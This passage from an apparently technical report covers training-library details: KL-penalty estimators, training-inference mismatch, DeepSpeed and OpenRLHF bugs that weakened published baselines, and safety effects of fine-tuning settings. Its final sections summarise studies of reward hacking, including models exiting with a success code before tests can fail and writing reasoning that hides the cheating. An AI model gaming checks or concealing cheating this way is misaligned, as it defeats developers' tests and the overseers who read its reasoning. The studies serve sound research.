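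One could argue that these approximations make little difference because most runs use a weak penalty or none. TRL sets the penalty to zero by default, and Pan found that the developers of four of the 13 large open models had removed it. When the penalty is weak, an error in its gradient is a small part of the total update. The NeMo-RL developer's experiments and the first Llama experiment support this view. In another test by Shah and colleagues, which involved predicting what a piece of code does, the model trained without a penalty did best.

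The reply is convincing for short runs with a reliable answer checker. It is weaker for people who turn the penalty on because they expect the policy to drift, since the two directions differ most when the policy has drifted. A small $\beta$ doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close, because a weaker penalty allows more drift, especially over long runs.

Some runs also need a penalty to remain stable. Zhang and Ba had to keep a small one to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. Shah and colleagues also needed one in asynchronous training, where the policy learns from answers that an older version of itself generated. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on number puzzles with answers up to 5, 10 or 20 versions out of date. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a strength of only 0.005 stabilized it when the estimator was k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.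 It remained unstable with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward.

Using k3 in the loss is less clearly a harmful bug, because it does restrain the policy, and the forward KL may even be better for some tasks. But a user who sets `beta` based on the GRPO formula does not get the penalty in that formula. With k1 in the loss, the user gets no penalty at all, even though the training log can still show an accurate KL divergence.

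### Two programs, two probabilities

The second approximation arises when a separate rollout engine, such as vLLM, generates the answers. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as GRPO assume that the trainer has the probability with which the policy sampled each token, but the engine and the trainer compute different probabilities even though both load the same weights. Setting `beta` to zero doesn't affect this approximation.

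The differences start with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Most training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258. GPUs usually keep extra digits while they add, so real errors are much smaller, but a language model performs billions of these operations, and errors in each layer carry over to the next.

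The two programs add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels, which are small GPU programs for single operations such as multiplying matrices. A rollout engine's kernels are designed to generate text quickly, while a trainer's must also support computing gradients. Even the same kernel can divide its work differently when the number of answers in a batch changes. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, because a rounding difference can change which components are chosen for a token, so the two programs run it through different weights.

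*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* gives an example from Qwen3-8B's answer to a competition problem.

After the words "The problem states", the rollout engine generated "that", while the trainer's most likely next token was a colon followed by a blank line. The engine and the trainer gave almost identical probabilities to most other tokens in the sentence. In the most extreme case that Yao, Liu and colleagues reported in August 2025, vLLM gave a token a probability of 1 and the trainer gave it 0.

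Sampling settings can add to the gap. Many engines can sample from only the most likely tokens, which raises the probabilities of those tokens. If the engine then reports the original probabilities, the trainer receives the wrong values even if both programs compute identically. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this reporting problem from numerical differences, because reporting the distribution the engine sampled from is enough to fix it.

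### What the mismatch does to training

Training is on-policy when the policy learns from answers generated by its current version. A mismatch makes the policy learn from a slightly different model's answers, so training unintentionally becomes off-policy.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch by comparing vLLM with VeXact, a rollout engine whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm without PPO's clipping. The run with vLLM improved at first, but after step 280 its reward on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward kept rising and reached 0.534.

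They also ran GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, the reward depended on which program supplied the old probabilities for GRPO's ratio. When the trainer recomputed them, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered and later collapsed to nearly zero. When vLLM supplied them, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Runs with other random seeds, another dataset and a small Llama model gave similar results, but all the experiments were on mathematics.

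The usual warning signs may not appear. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the measured KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. The average difference between the two programs was also small. Only a few tokens in each batch differed a lot, some by a factor of almost three.

Strangely, the mismatch can grow during training, although the software stays the same. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, offer an explanation. Let $p$ be the trainer's probability for a token, $q$ the rollout engine's, and $X$ the token's contribution to the objective. The trainer should average $X$ over tokens drawn from $p$, but they come from $q$. For a single token,

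$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[X] = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[X\,\frac{q}{p}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p}[X] + \text{Cov}_{p}\!\left(X, \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

The last step holds because $q/p$ averages 1 over tokens drawn from $p$. The covariance is an unintended extra term in the objective. It is larger when the engine generates helpful tokens more often than the trainer's probabilities imply, so training can raise the objective by increasing this mismatch between the two programs.

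### Truncated importance sampling

The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's loss by $p/q$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $q$ is the rollout engine's. If the engine samples a token 20% of the time and the trainer's probability is 10%, the token appears twice as often as it should, so its loss gets a weight of one half. Tokens that the engine rarely samples can get very large weights. If the engine's probability is 0.1% and the trainer's is 20%, the weight is 200, and a single token can dominate the update.

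Yao and colleagues therefore proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS), which caps the weight at a constant $C$:

$$\text{weight} = \min\left(\frac{p}{q},\, C\right)$$

With $C = 2$, the rare token counts twice instead of 200 times. The cap makes the correction slightly wrong on average but much less noisy. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper limit on the gradient's error for a mixture-of-experts model. The limit was more than twenty times as high with the exact correction weights as with no correction.

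Most of the evidence suggests that TIS helps. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the workshop paper on the method, reports that TIS improves ordinary bfloat16 training and keeps it stable even when the engine uses much less precise numbers to save time. TIS doesn't change either program's probabilities, but when Dong and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B in verl, the mismatch grew much more slowly and validation scores improved, as their explanation predicts. The mismatch didn't disappear, and stricter clipping of individual tokens made it grow faster.

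TIS alone may not be enough for a long run. In the experiments with VeXact, the results closest to training without a mismatch came from combining TIS with a rule that discards whole answers on which the two programs disagree too much. The researchers could choose suitable limits because they had VeXact to compare against, which most users don't have. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that corrections of this kind sometimes only postponed a collapse.

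The right correction also depends on the cause of the mismatch. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch* describes experiments with score centering, which subtracts the average drift caused by the mismatch instead of reweighting tokens. Score centering alone worked best when the engine used low-precision numbers. When the engine received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering underperformed unless it was combined with importance sampling.

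Small details of a correction can matter as much as the choice to use one. Yu and colleagues proposed a cap that tightens as the model becomes more certain of a token, and it had the highest average score of the methods they compared on three mixture-of-experts models. In their first version, the cap for near-certain tokens was so tight that rounding in the stored probabilities triggered it. This lowered the average score from 34.8 to 29.0, a problem they fixed by setting a minimum width.

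Other fixes reduce the mismatch itself. Kernels that always add numbers in the same order make the two programs agree, but they are slower. For mixture-of-experts models, it helps if the trainer reuses the engine's choice of experts. Some researchers have found that training is more stable in float16 than in bfloat16. Float16 is an older 16-bit format that stores numbers about eight times more precisely but covers a much smaller range.

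Six of the seven libraries that Pan tracked include TIS, but only TRL turns it on by default, and only when the user generates answers with vLLM. verl's *Rollout Correction* lists differences in number format and software among the causes of off-policy training and describes a set of corrections that users have to configure. Pan found no report on a large open model that listed TIS as part of the final training method. Ring-1T's developers tried it but chose instead to ignore tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. The models in these reports are very large mixture-of-experts models, where the mismatch tends to be worst, so TIS may still be a reasonable default for the smaller models that most TRL users train.

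TRL's default also means that turning on vLLM to generate answers faster changes the loss. This adds both a new source of mismatch and a correction for it, and either could explain why the results differ from an earlier run without vLLM.

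## How one bug weakened the baselines of many papers

Unlike default settings and approximations, which people mostly choose and document, a bug changes training without anyone intending it, and in widely shared code it can affect many projects at once. In April 2026, Alexis Limozin and colleagues reported that two bugs in shared libraries had lowered the scores of models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a standard method. Researchers had used such scores as baselines to compare their new methods against, so those methods looked better than they were.

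### The lost gradients

The more harmful bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over many GPUs. It appeared only when users combined two common ways of saving GPU memory.

One is gradient accumulation, which splits a batch into micro-batches. The GPU computes a gradient for each in turn, and the optimizer updates the weights only after the software has added up the gradients. In an example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, four micro-batches of eight examples have the same effect as one batch of 32. The other is offloading, which moves the optimizer to the computer's main processor, the CPU, and its larger memory. The AdamW optimizer keeps two running records for every weight. At four bytes each, these take up 56 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights, so offloading them frees a lot of GPU memory.

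With both switched on, DeepSpeed keeps a running total of the gradients in the CPU's memory. A September 2024 change meant to repair this total broke it. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, the older code had numbered the micro-batches inconsistently and copied gradients at the wrong moments. The new code copied the first micro-batch's gradient to the CPU but didn't add the later ones. DeepSpeed's eventual repair, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, describes every gradient after the first as effectively lost. Limozin and colleagues write that the bug dropped "intermediate" micro-batches, so the last one may also have been counted.

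If a batch of 64 examples is split into eight micro-batches, the GPU processes all 64 examples, but only the first eight affect the weight update. Three passes through 46,000 examples would then amount to training on about 17,000 examples instead of 138,000. The total gradient is also too small, but AdamW mostly cancels out changes in scale, so the lost examples probably do more harm.

TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory can all use DeepSpeed, which could expose their users to the bug. It affected only people who combined offloading, gradient accumulation and either ZeRO 1 or ZeRO 2, DeepSpeed's first two levels of splitting training state across GPUs. Someone who ran TRL on a single GPU without DeepSpeed was unaffected.

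### An average of averages

The other bug was in OpenRLHF's own code. When several GPUs share a batch, each one processes different examples, so their token counts are rarely equal. OpenRLHF averaged the loss over the tokens on each GPU and then averaged the results across GPUs, as if every GPU had the same number of tokens.

Say that one GPU has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The correct average and OpenRLHF's are

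$$\frac{10 \times 2.0 + 90 \times 1.0}{100} = 1.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{2.0 + 1.0}{2} = 1.5$$

The gradient has the same problem. Each token on the first GPU gets a weight of 1/20 and each token on the second gets 1/180, so a token on the first GPU affects the update nine times as much. Some versions of GRPO weight short answers more heavily by design, but this bug made a token's weight depend on which other examples happened to be on the same GPU.

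To fix this, each GPU needs the total token count across all GPUs. It divides its summed loss by that count and multiplies by the number of GPUs, which cancels the later averaging. In the example, the GPUs get 20/100 × 2 = 0.4 and 90/100 × 2 = 1.8, which average to 1.1.

Programmers already knew about this type of mistake. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) had publicized it that October for gradient accumulation, where the unequal groups are successive micro-batches instead of GPUs. One researcher had noticed the problem in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it the week before Unsloth's post. Unsloth's developers trained with a total batch of 16 examples, split in five different ways. The training loss should have been the same each time, but it was higher with more micro-batches. The loss curves matched when the developers removed the division by the number of tokens, so the cause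 was that division and not the rounding errors some people had suspected.

They also offer a proof that the faulty average is always too high, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss, regardless of length. If the 10 tokens above had an average loss of 1.0 and the 90 tokens 2.0, the faulty average would be 1.5, which is lower than the correct 1.9. In practice the faulty average tends to be too high, probably because the model has less context in short texts, which makes each token harder to predict.

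On 17 October 2024, Unsloth announced a fix for Hugging Face's trainers that the two had worked on together. OpenRLHF has separate training code, so this fix didn't help its users, and Limozin and colleagues still found the GPU version of the mistake in OpenRLHF 0.9.10. NVIDIA's developers avoided the mistake in NeMo-RL. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* works through a similar example, with groups of 10 and 6 tokens, and explains that the library passes the total token count to the loss function.

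### What the repairs did to the scores

Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of each bug by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with and without the fixes. They also trained it in verl, whose developers had written their supervised training code independently. The verl runs used PyTorch's own tool for splitting models instead of DeepSpeed.

| Supervised training code | Average score |
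|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| OpenRLHF with only the averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| OpenRLHF with only the offloading fixed | 53.4 |
| OpenRLHF with both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

Fixing the offloading bug alone recovered 5.1 of the 5.7 points. The agreement with verl is good evidence that no other large error remained, because two separately written programs are unlikely to contain different bugs that lower the score by the same amount.

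Each of these scores comes from a single training run with one random seed, so the 0.6 to 0.8 point difference from the averaging bug could be luck. A five-point difference is much harder to explain by luck, and it has a clear mechanism. Limozin and colleagues give an average of 52.2 for corrected supervised training in verl in their main comparison, not 53.8, so small differences between the two sets of results don't mean much.

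### Why the ranking of methods changed

The affected papers were about mixed-policy methods, which combine supervised and reinforcement learning in one stage. The usual approach first trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train it on its own attempts. Critics argue that imitation teaches a model to copy a style but not to reason. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), for example, describes supervised training as producing "superficial and rigid imitation".

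That paper introduced LUFFY, which adds an expert's answer to each group of answers the policy generates. ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and supervised training on the problems the policy can't solve. SRFT adds the two losses, with weights that change during training. HPT uses the expert's answer only if all of the policy's attempts fail, and Prefix-RFT gives the policy the beginning of an expert's answer to complete. All five reportedly beat the usual sequence.

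They no longer did once Limozin and colleagues corrected the supervised stage. The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests and three general ones.

| Training | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Corrected SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| Corrected SFT, then 500 steps | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT, the best mixed-policy method | 53.2 | 62.5 |

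The full sequence beat SRFT by 3.8 points in mathematics, the subject of the training, but SRFT was still ahead on the general tests.

The full sequence also had some advantages. Its supervised stage processed 138,000 expert answers, counting repeats, compared with 64,000 for LUFFY. The 500-step version also used about twice as much computation as LUFFY, based on Limozin and colleagues' estimates for the short version. The short version is therefore a better test. It used a little over half as much computation as LUFFY and still beat every mixed-policy method in mathematics, though it led SRFT by only 2.4 points.

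The gap was much wider on Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with less mathematical training. The corrected sequence averaged 43.7 on five mathematics tests, 22.2 points more than HPT, the best mixed-policy method. Supervised training alone reached 33.9, which also beat all five mixed-policy methods. Scores for three of those methods, including HPT, came from papers that used a different chat template, so they aren't fully comparable. But LUFFY and ReLIFT, which didn't have that difference, scored even lower, at 14.4 and 15.6.

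Limozin and colleagues attribute the Llama result to a lack of reward. A model that almost never solves a problem gets hardly any signal from its own attempts, and one expert answer per group doesn't make up for this. LUFFY and ReLIFT did not reach a training reward of 30% within 500 steps. After supervised training, the model started reinforcement learning with a reward of about 60%.

### What the bugs don't explain

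The two bugs were not the only reason for the weak baselines. The five papers got their supervised results in different ways:

| Method | Problem with the supervised baseline |
|---|---|
| LUFFY | Trained in OpenRLHF, which had both bugs |
| Prefix-RFT | Took its baselines from LUFFY |
| ReLIFT | Trained in LLaMA-Factory, probably with the offloading bug, but the exact settings aren't public |
| SRFT | Used a learning rate ten times lower than the others |
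| HPT | Gives no details of its supervised training |

The bugs clearly affected LUFFY's baseline and Prefix-RFT's, which was copied from it. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that they are only assuming the bugs affected the ReLIFT and HPT baselines. SRFT's low learning rate would have weakened its baseline even without the bugs.

A rough calculation suggests that the bugs were not the only cause of low baselines. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a mixed-policy method, reports a score of 44.1 for supervised training with the same model, training data and mathematics tests. The corrected score is 52.2, about eight points higher, but the two bugs together lowered the score by only 5.7 points when Limozin and colleagues reproduced them. The remaining two or three points may come from settings such as the learning rate, or from differences in testing.

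The length of supervised training also matters. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics examples for either 2 or 32 passes through the data. Before reinforcement learning, the longer training gave a slightly better score on one test, 15.8% compared with 15.2%. But that model improved much less during reinforcement learning, because it put so much probability on its likeliest answers that it rarely produced others. Choosing the model with the best score after supervised training could therefore produce a weak baseline for the two stages combined, even without a bug.

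Mixed-policy methods can also be hard to reproduce. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that the version of SRFT included with HPT's code kept collapsing, and suggests that a cautious learning rate may have held back the model SRFT's developers released. With only 128 expert examples, HPT worked better when it used supervised training alone. The published scores of the new methods may therefore also understate how well they can perform.

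Limozin and colleagues tested two models trained on mathematics. They didn't test whether adding a mixed-policy stage after a proper supervised stage would help. The mixed-policy papers didn't include this test either, since they proposed their methods as a replacement for the two-stage sequence. So the correction removes the evidence that these methods are better than the sequence, but it doesn't show that mixing the two kinds of training is useless.

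### Why nobody noticed

Neither bug stopped a training run. In January 2021, DeepSpeed users who combined offloading with gradient accumulation got an error message. In a discussion preserved by Lightrun, a developer reproduced the error and started to investigate. After the 2024 change, the same combination ran to the end and produced a working model.

The training log looked normal too. A gradient from eight examples still points in roughly the right direction, so the loss goes down, but less efficiently. The reported size of the gradient was too small, but a user who had never seen the correct value would have no reason to be suspicious. The error became obvious only when Limozin plotted runs with and without offloading alongside a run in verl.

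DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* shows this with another bug. In one configuration, DeepSpeed added the last micro-batch's gradient only after the GPUs had combined the others, so each GPU used its own version of that gradient. The developer trained a small model twice for ten steps with the same data, random seed and total batch size, changing only how the batch was divided. The losses were 6.896 and 6.999, and neither looks wrong by itself. After the fix, they were 6.9057 and 6.9059.

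A baseline seems credible when it agrees with other papers. If several groups use the same faulty code or copy each other's numbers, their low baselines appear to confirm one another. Researchers also have less reason to investigate a weak baseline than a weak result for their own method. These bugs could change how methods ranked because they were in the general supervised training code, not in the code specific to the new methods, and so did not lower both results equally.

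According to DeepSpeed's description of the fix, a comment on the original pull request had already pointed out the offloading bug, but it stayed in the code for about a year and a half.

### Corrections in the code and in the literature

DeepSpeed's maintainers merged Limozin's repair and included it in version 0.19.0. The release notes list two more fixes for lost gradients, one of them for the bug with the last micro-batch. The other, *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, deals with runs that compute several gradients per step without using the normal accumulation setting, where DeepSpeed had kept only the last gradient. This fix also adds automated tests, including one that should catch the original offloading bug if it returns.

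Microsoft's manual, *DeepSpeed* (2026), had reached version 0.19.2 by 11 June. Anyone who has stayed on an older version of DeepSpeed to keep results consistent still has the bug. Limozin and colleagues also submitted a fix for the averaging bug to OpenRLHF, but its maintainers had apparently not merged it when the paper came out.

The research literature has no equivalent of a new software release that fixes a bug. None of the affected papers' authors seem to have replied publicly. Runze Liu and colleagues accept the correction and describe carefully controlled supervised training followed by reinforcement learning as a strong baseline. One of Liu's coauthors, Yuqian Fu, has the same name as SRFT's first author and may be the same person. Limozin and colleagues list seven more methods whose supervised baselines may need checking.

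Zhong and colleagues published their paper in October 2026, six months after the correction, but did not cite it. They report an average mathematics score of 49.1 for their new method, MOER, and 48.2 for the usual sequence. Corrected supervised training alone reaches 52.2. On three general tests, they report 59.0 for MOER and 44.8 for the sequence, and they attribute the lower score to overfitting during the supervised stage. Limozin and colleagues got 59.9 on the same tests with the corrected sequence. The testing procedures may differ, and something other than the bugs may have lowered Zhong and colleagues' baseline. But the overfitting they describe may be a flaw in their baseline rather than in the two-stage approach.

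## What library choices do to a model's safety

Most of the comparisons so far use mathematics scores, which can miss damage to safety because a model can lose its safety training while keeping its abilities. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, added random noise to a chat model's weights. At one noise level, the model no longer refused harmful requests, while its score for following ordinary instructions was declining only slowly.

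Few safety experiments test libraries directly. Researchers usually vary one setting, such as the learning rate, that a library would otherwise set by default. None of the experiments below compares the defaults of two libraries, so conclusions about any particular library are mostly inferred.

### Learning rate and batch size

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Kim and colleagues tested how much of this comes from poor settings. They trained three small chat models on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 general instructions and answers, first with standard settings and then with the best learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation they found. The table shows how often the models complied with plainly harmful requests (AdvBench) and disguised ones (WildJailbreak), and their scores on harmless prompts.

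| Model | Settings | AdvBench (lower is safer) | WildJailbreak (lower is safer) | Harmless prompts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Standard | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| | Tuned | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Standard | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| | Tuned | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3-3B | Standard | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| | Tuned | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6% |

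Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation steps generally made the models safer. This was probably not because they learned less, since Kim and colleagues trained for more passes where learning was slow, and the Llama model's instruction-following score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. They think that large, noisy updates push the weights out of a narrow region in which the safety training still works. Consistent with this, models whose weights had moved further complied with more harmful requests.

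The gains are much smaller on disguised requests, and all three tuned models did worse on harmless prompts, so the gains may come partly from the models refusing more requests of every kind. The Llama model also improved from 32.6% to 37.2% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This benchmark is related to honesty, but it doesn't test whether a model deceives people.

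Chance can also produce large differences. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) repeated training runs with five random seeds and tested each model on 440 unsafe instructions. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% of them after one run and 82% after another. Kim and colleagues' 11-point improvement for Llama on AdvBench is not much larger than this 9-point gap, though the tests differ. Their improvements of 50 points for Qwen and 31 for Phi are much harder to attribute to chance.

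The training data can matter more than any of these settings. When Kim and colleagues trained the Llama model on 15,000 examples from another instruction collection, ORCA, it complied with none of the harmful requests. A library's default learning rate could therefore be safe with one dataset and harmful with another.

These results also suggest that the DeepSpeed offloading bug, which reduced the effective batch size, may have made some models less safe, but Limozin and colleagues didn't measure refusals.

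### Chat template and system prompt

A chat template can add a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) tested whether it matters at what stage this prompt is present. It trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, and then tested the model on the harmful requests in AdvBench with a system prompt asking for safe answers. The model complied with 7.69% of the requests when training had also used that prompt. When training had used one of two other templates and the safety prompt was added only for the test, it complied with 2.12% or 0.77%.

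This is awkward for library developers, because a trainer that applies the model's own template normally makes the prompt format in training match the format in later use. Matching the two is sensible for teaching the model a task and getting it to stop in the right place, but in this experiment it made the model less safe.

Further evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on subtly harmful advice. In some runs they replaced its default system prompt with "You are an evil, malicious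 assistant." This made the model safer afterwards. Its rate of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 25.3% to 16.5% after training on legal advice, and from 19.8% to 9.8% after medical advice. A possible explanation is that a model already told to be evil has to change less to fit the data.

A system prompt that a template inserts without the user noticing could therefore affect safety as well as formatting. Neither experiment tested the default templates of particular libraries.

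### Which tokens the loss covers

Libraries can compute the loss on the whole conversation or only on the assistant's answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using only the answers, because training on the user's questions wastes part of the learning signal and can make the model memorize them. This argument is about quality, and direct comparisons of how the two options affect safety are hard to find.

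There are reasons to expect some effect on safety. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so changing a small part of the text could have a large effect. The user's words can also change what a model learns from an answer. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared two datasets with identical insecure code, one of which presented it as educational, and found that the model's training signals differed. *TAME* (2026) tries to identify which tokens within the answers cause emergent misalignment.

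However, this work leaves open what happens when the user's messages count towards the loss. If the data includes harmful requests with polite refusals, the model would learn to write both. Experiments are needed to test whether that weakens the refusals. This matters for TRL's users because whether their data's user messages count towards the loss by default depends on how the data file is organized.

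### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Many people save memory by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ sets the size of the small matrices, and $\alpha$ scales their effect. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA with rank 32 trains about 262,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

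Most of LoRA's safety advantage in Kim and colleagues' experiment came from comparing it with badly tuned full fine-tuning. After training on Dolly, the Llama model complied with 3.7% of AdvBench's harmful requests with LoRA and 16.0% with full fine-tuning, but tuning the settings for full fine-tuning reduced that to 4.6%.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) also shows that the learning rate can distort comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The study trained classifiers to recognize unsafe prompts, with 15 random seeds for each method. The first comparison was inconclusive, but after the learning rate was tuned separately for each method, LoRA scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, close enough to count as equivalent. These scores measure a safety filter's accuracy, not a chat model's own behavior, but the learning rate can distort any comparison of the two methods.

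LoRA can produce a less safe model than full fine-tuning when the training data contains harmful examples. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that LoRA versions of LLaVA, a model that takes images and text as input, complied with more harmful requests than fully fine-tuned versions trained on the same data. When the researchers removed the few harmful examples from that data, the two methods performed similarly. LoRA seems to have been better at learning from a small number of examples, including the harmful ones.

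That ability is useful when the examples are refusals. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that adding refusals with LoRA made models safer with almost no loss of general performance, and *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for reasoning models. The safety of either method therefore depends on whether the data contains the behavior the user wants to keep out, so neither is a safe default.

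### What the KL penalty was meant to prevent

The KL penalty was originally a safeguard against over-optimization, in which a policy keeps earning more reward while its answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained a second reward model, the proxy, to imitate it, and then trained policies to score well with the proxy. The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score's change follows

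$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$. The formula returns to zero at $e \cdot d^*$, so a policy that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best distance has lost everything it gained.

In these experiments, a penalty on distance only made the gold score level off earlier. At any given distance, a policy trained with the penalty was no better than one trained without it. The effect resembled stopping the run early, and the researchers turned the penalty off for their other reinforcement learning experiments.

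A researcher with a gold reward model can pick the best checkpoint, but most users can't tell when to stop training because they have only the proxy, whose score keeps rising. For them, a strong enough penalty may prevent some of the damage, as stopping early would, by automatically slowing changes to the policy.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

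TRL's maintainers set the penalty's default strength to zero, citing evidence from tasks with checkable answers. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that several developers have dropped the penalty for such tasks because it slows training. But they warn that dropping it when training with a reward model or an AI judge risks reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways the developer didn't intend. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found that training on a reward model alone for clinical counseling and creative writing kept raising the reward model's score, but results on outside tests eventually declined.

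### Does the penalty prevent reward hacking?

Recent tests suggest that restoring the penalty is not enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with an AI judge based on Qwen3-14B, using no penalty and penalty strengths of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. When a stronger model graded the results, all the policies showed similar reward hacking. The tested range covers the values in verl's example scripts and the defaults in OpenRLHF and EasyDeL.

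Ackermann and colleagues had more success with a different safeguard, a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient. It favors solutions whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly. They argue that exploits, such as a particular format that makes a judge accept a wrong answer, tend to be fragile. Their method beat the KL penalty across their experiments with reward models, answer checkers and AI judges. The mathematical argument relies on assumptions that don't strictly hold for language models, so the experiments are the better evidence.

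Checkable rewards aren't safe from hacking either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, March 2026) describes models trained to solve programming problems in an environment with deliberate loopholes. The researchers built their training code on TRL, so this is the closest thing to a direct test of a TRL default. One loophole let the model's program exit with a success code before the tests could fail. The prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them.

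Four models, each trained with KL penalty strengths of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, all learned to cheat at most of these strengths. Zichen Liu and colleagues' argument that training with an answer checker doesn't need a KL penalty therefore holds only if the model can't manipulate the checker.

The penalty's effect on wider misbehavior is less clear. Golechha and colleagues report more misalignment without it, and in a separate series of runs with Olmo-32B, the two highest misalignment scores (8.6% and 4.9%) came from runs with no penalty. But Olmo-7B scored 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it at a strength of 0.02. The comparison runs without loopholes also used 0.02, so a run with loopholes and no penalty differs from them in both the loopholes and the penalty.

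The models' written reasoning was also less honest with the penalty. With a penalty of 0.02, the Olmo models more often wrote as if they were trying to solve the problem and then cheated anyway, while without one they were more likely to mention the cheating. If the effect is real, the penalty would have both benefits and drawbacks for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs and don't claim to have established the effect.

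*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards preserves a model's safety guardrails. But it considers training with a KL constraint, so the result may not carry over to TRL's default. Shah and colleagues say the KL penalty is partly meant to prevent forgetting, but their main tests didn't cover refusals of harmful requests.

### A KL term in supervised fine-tuning

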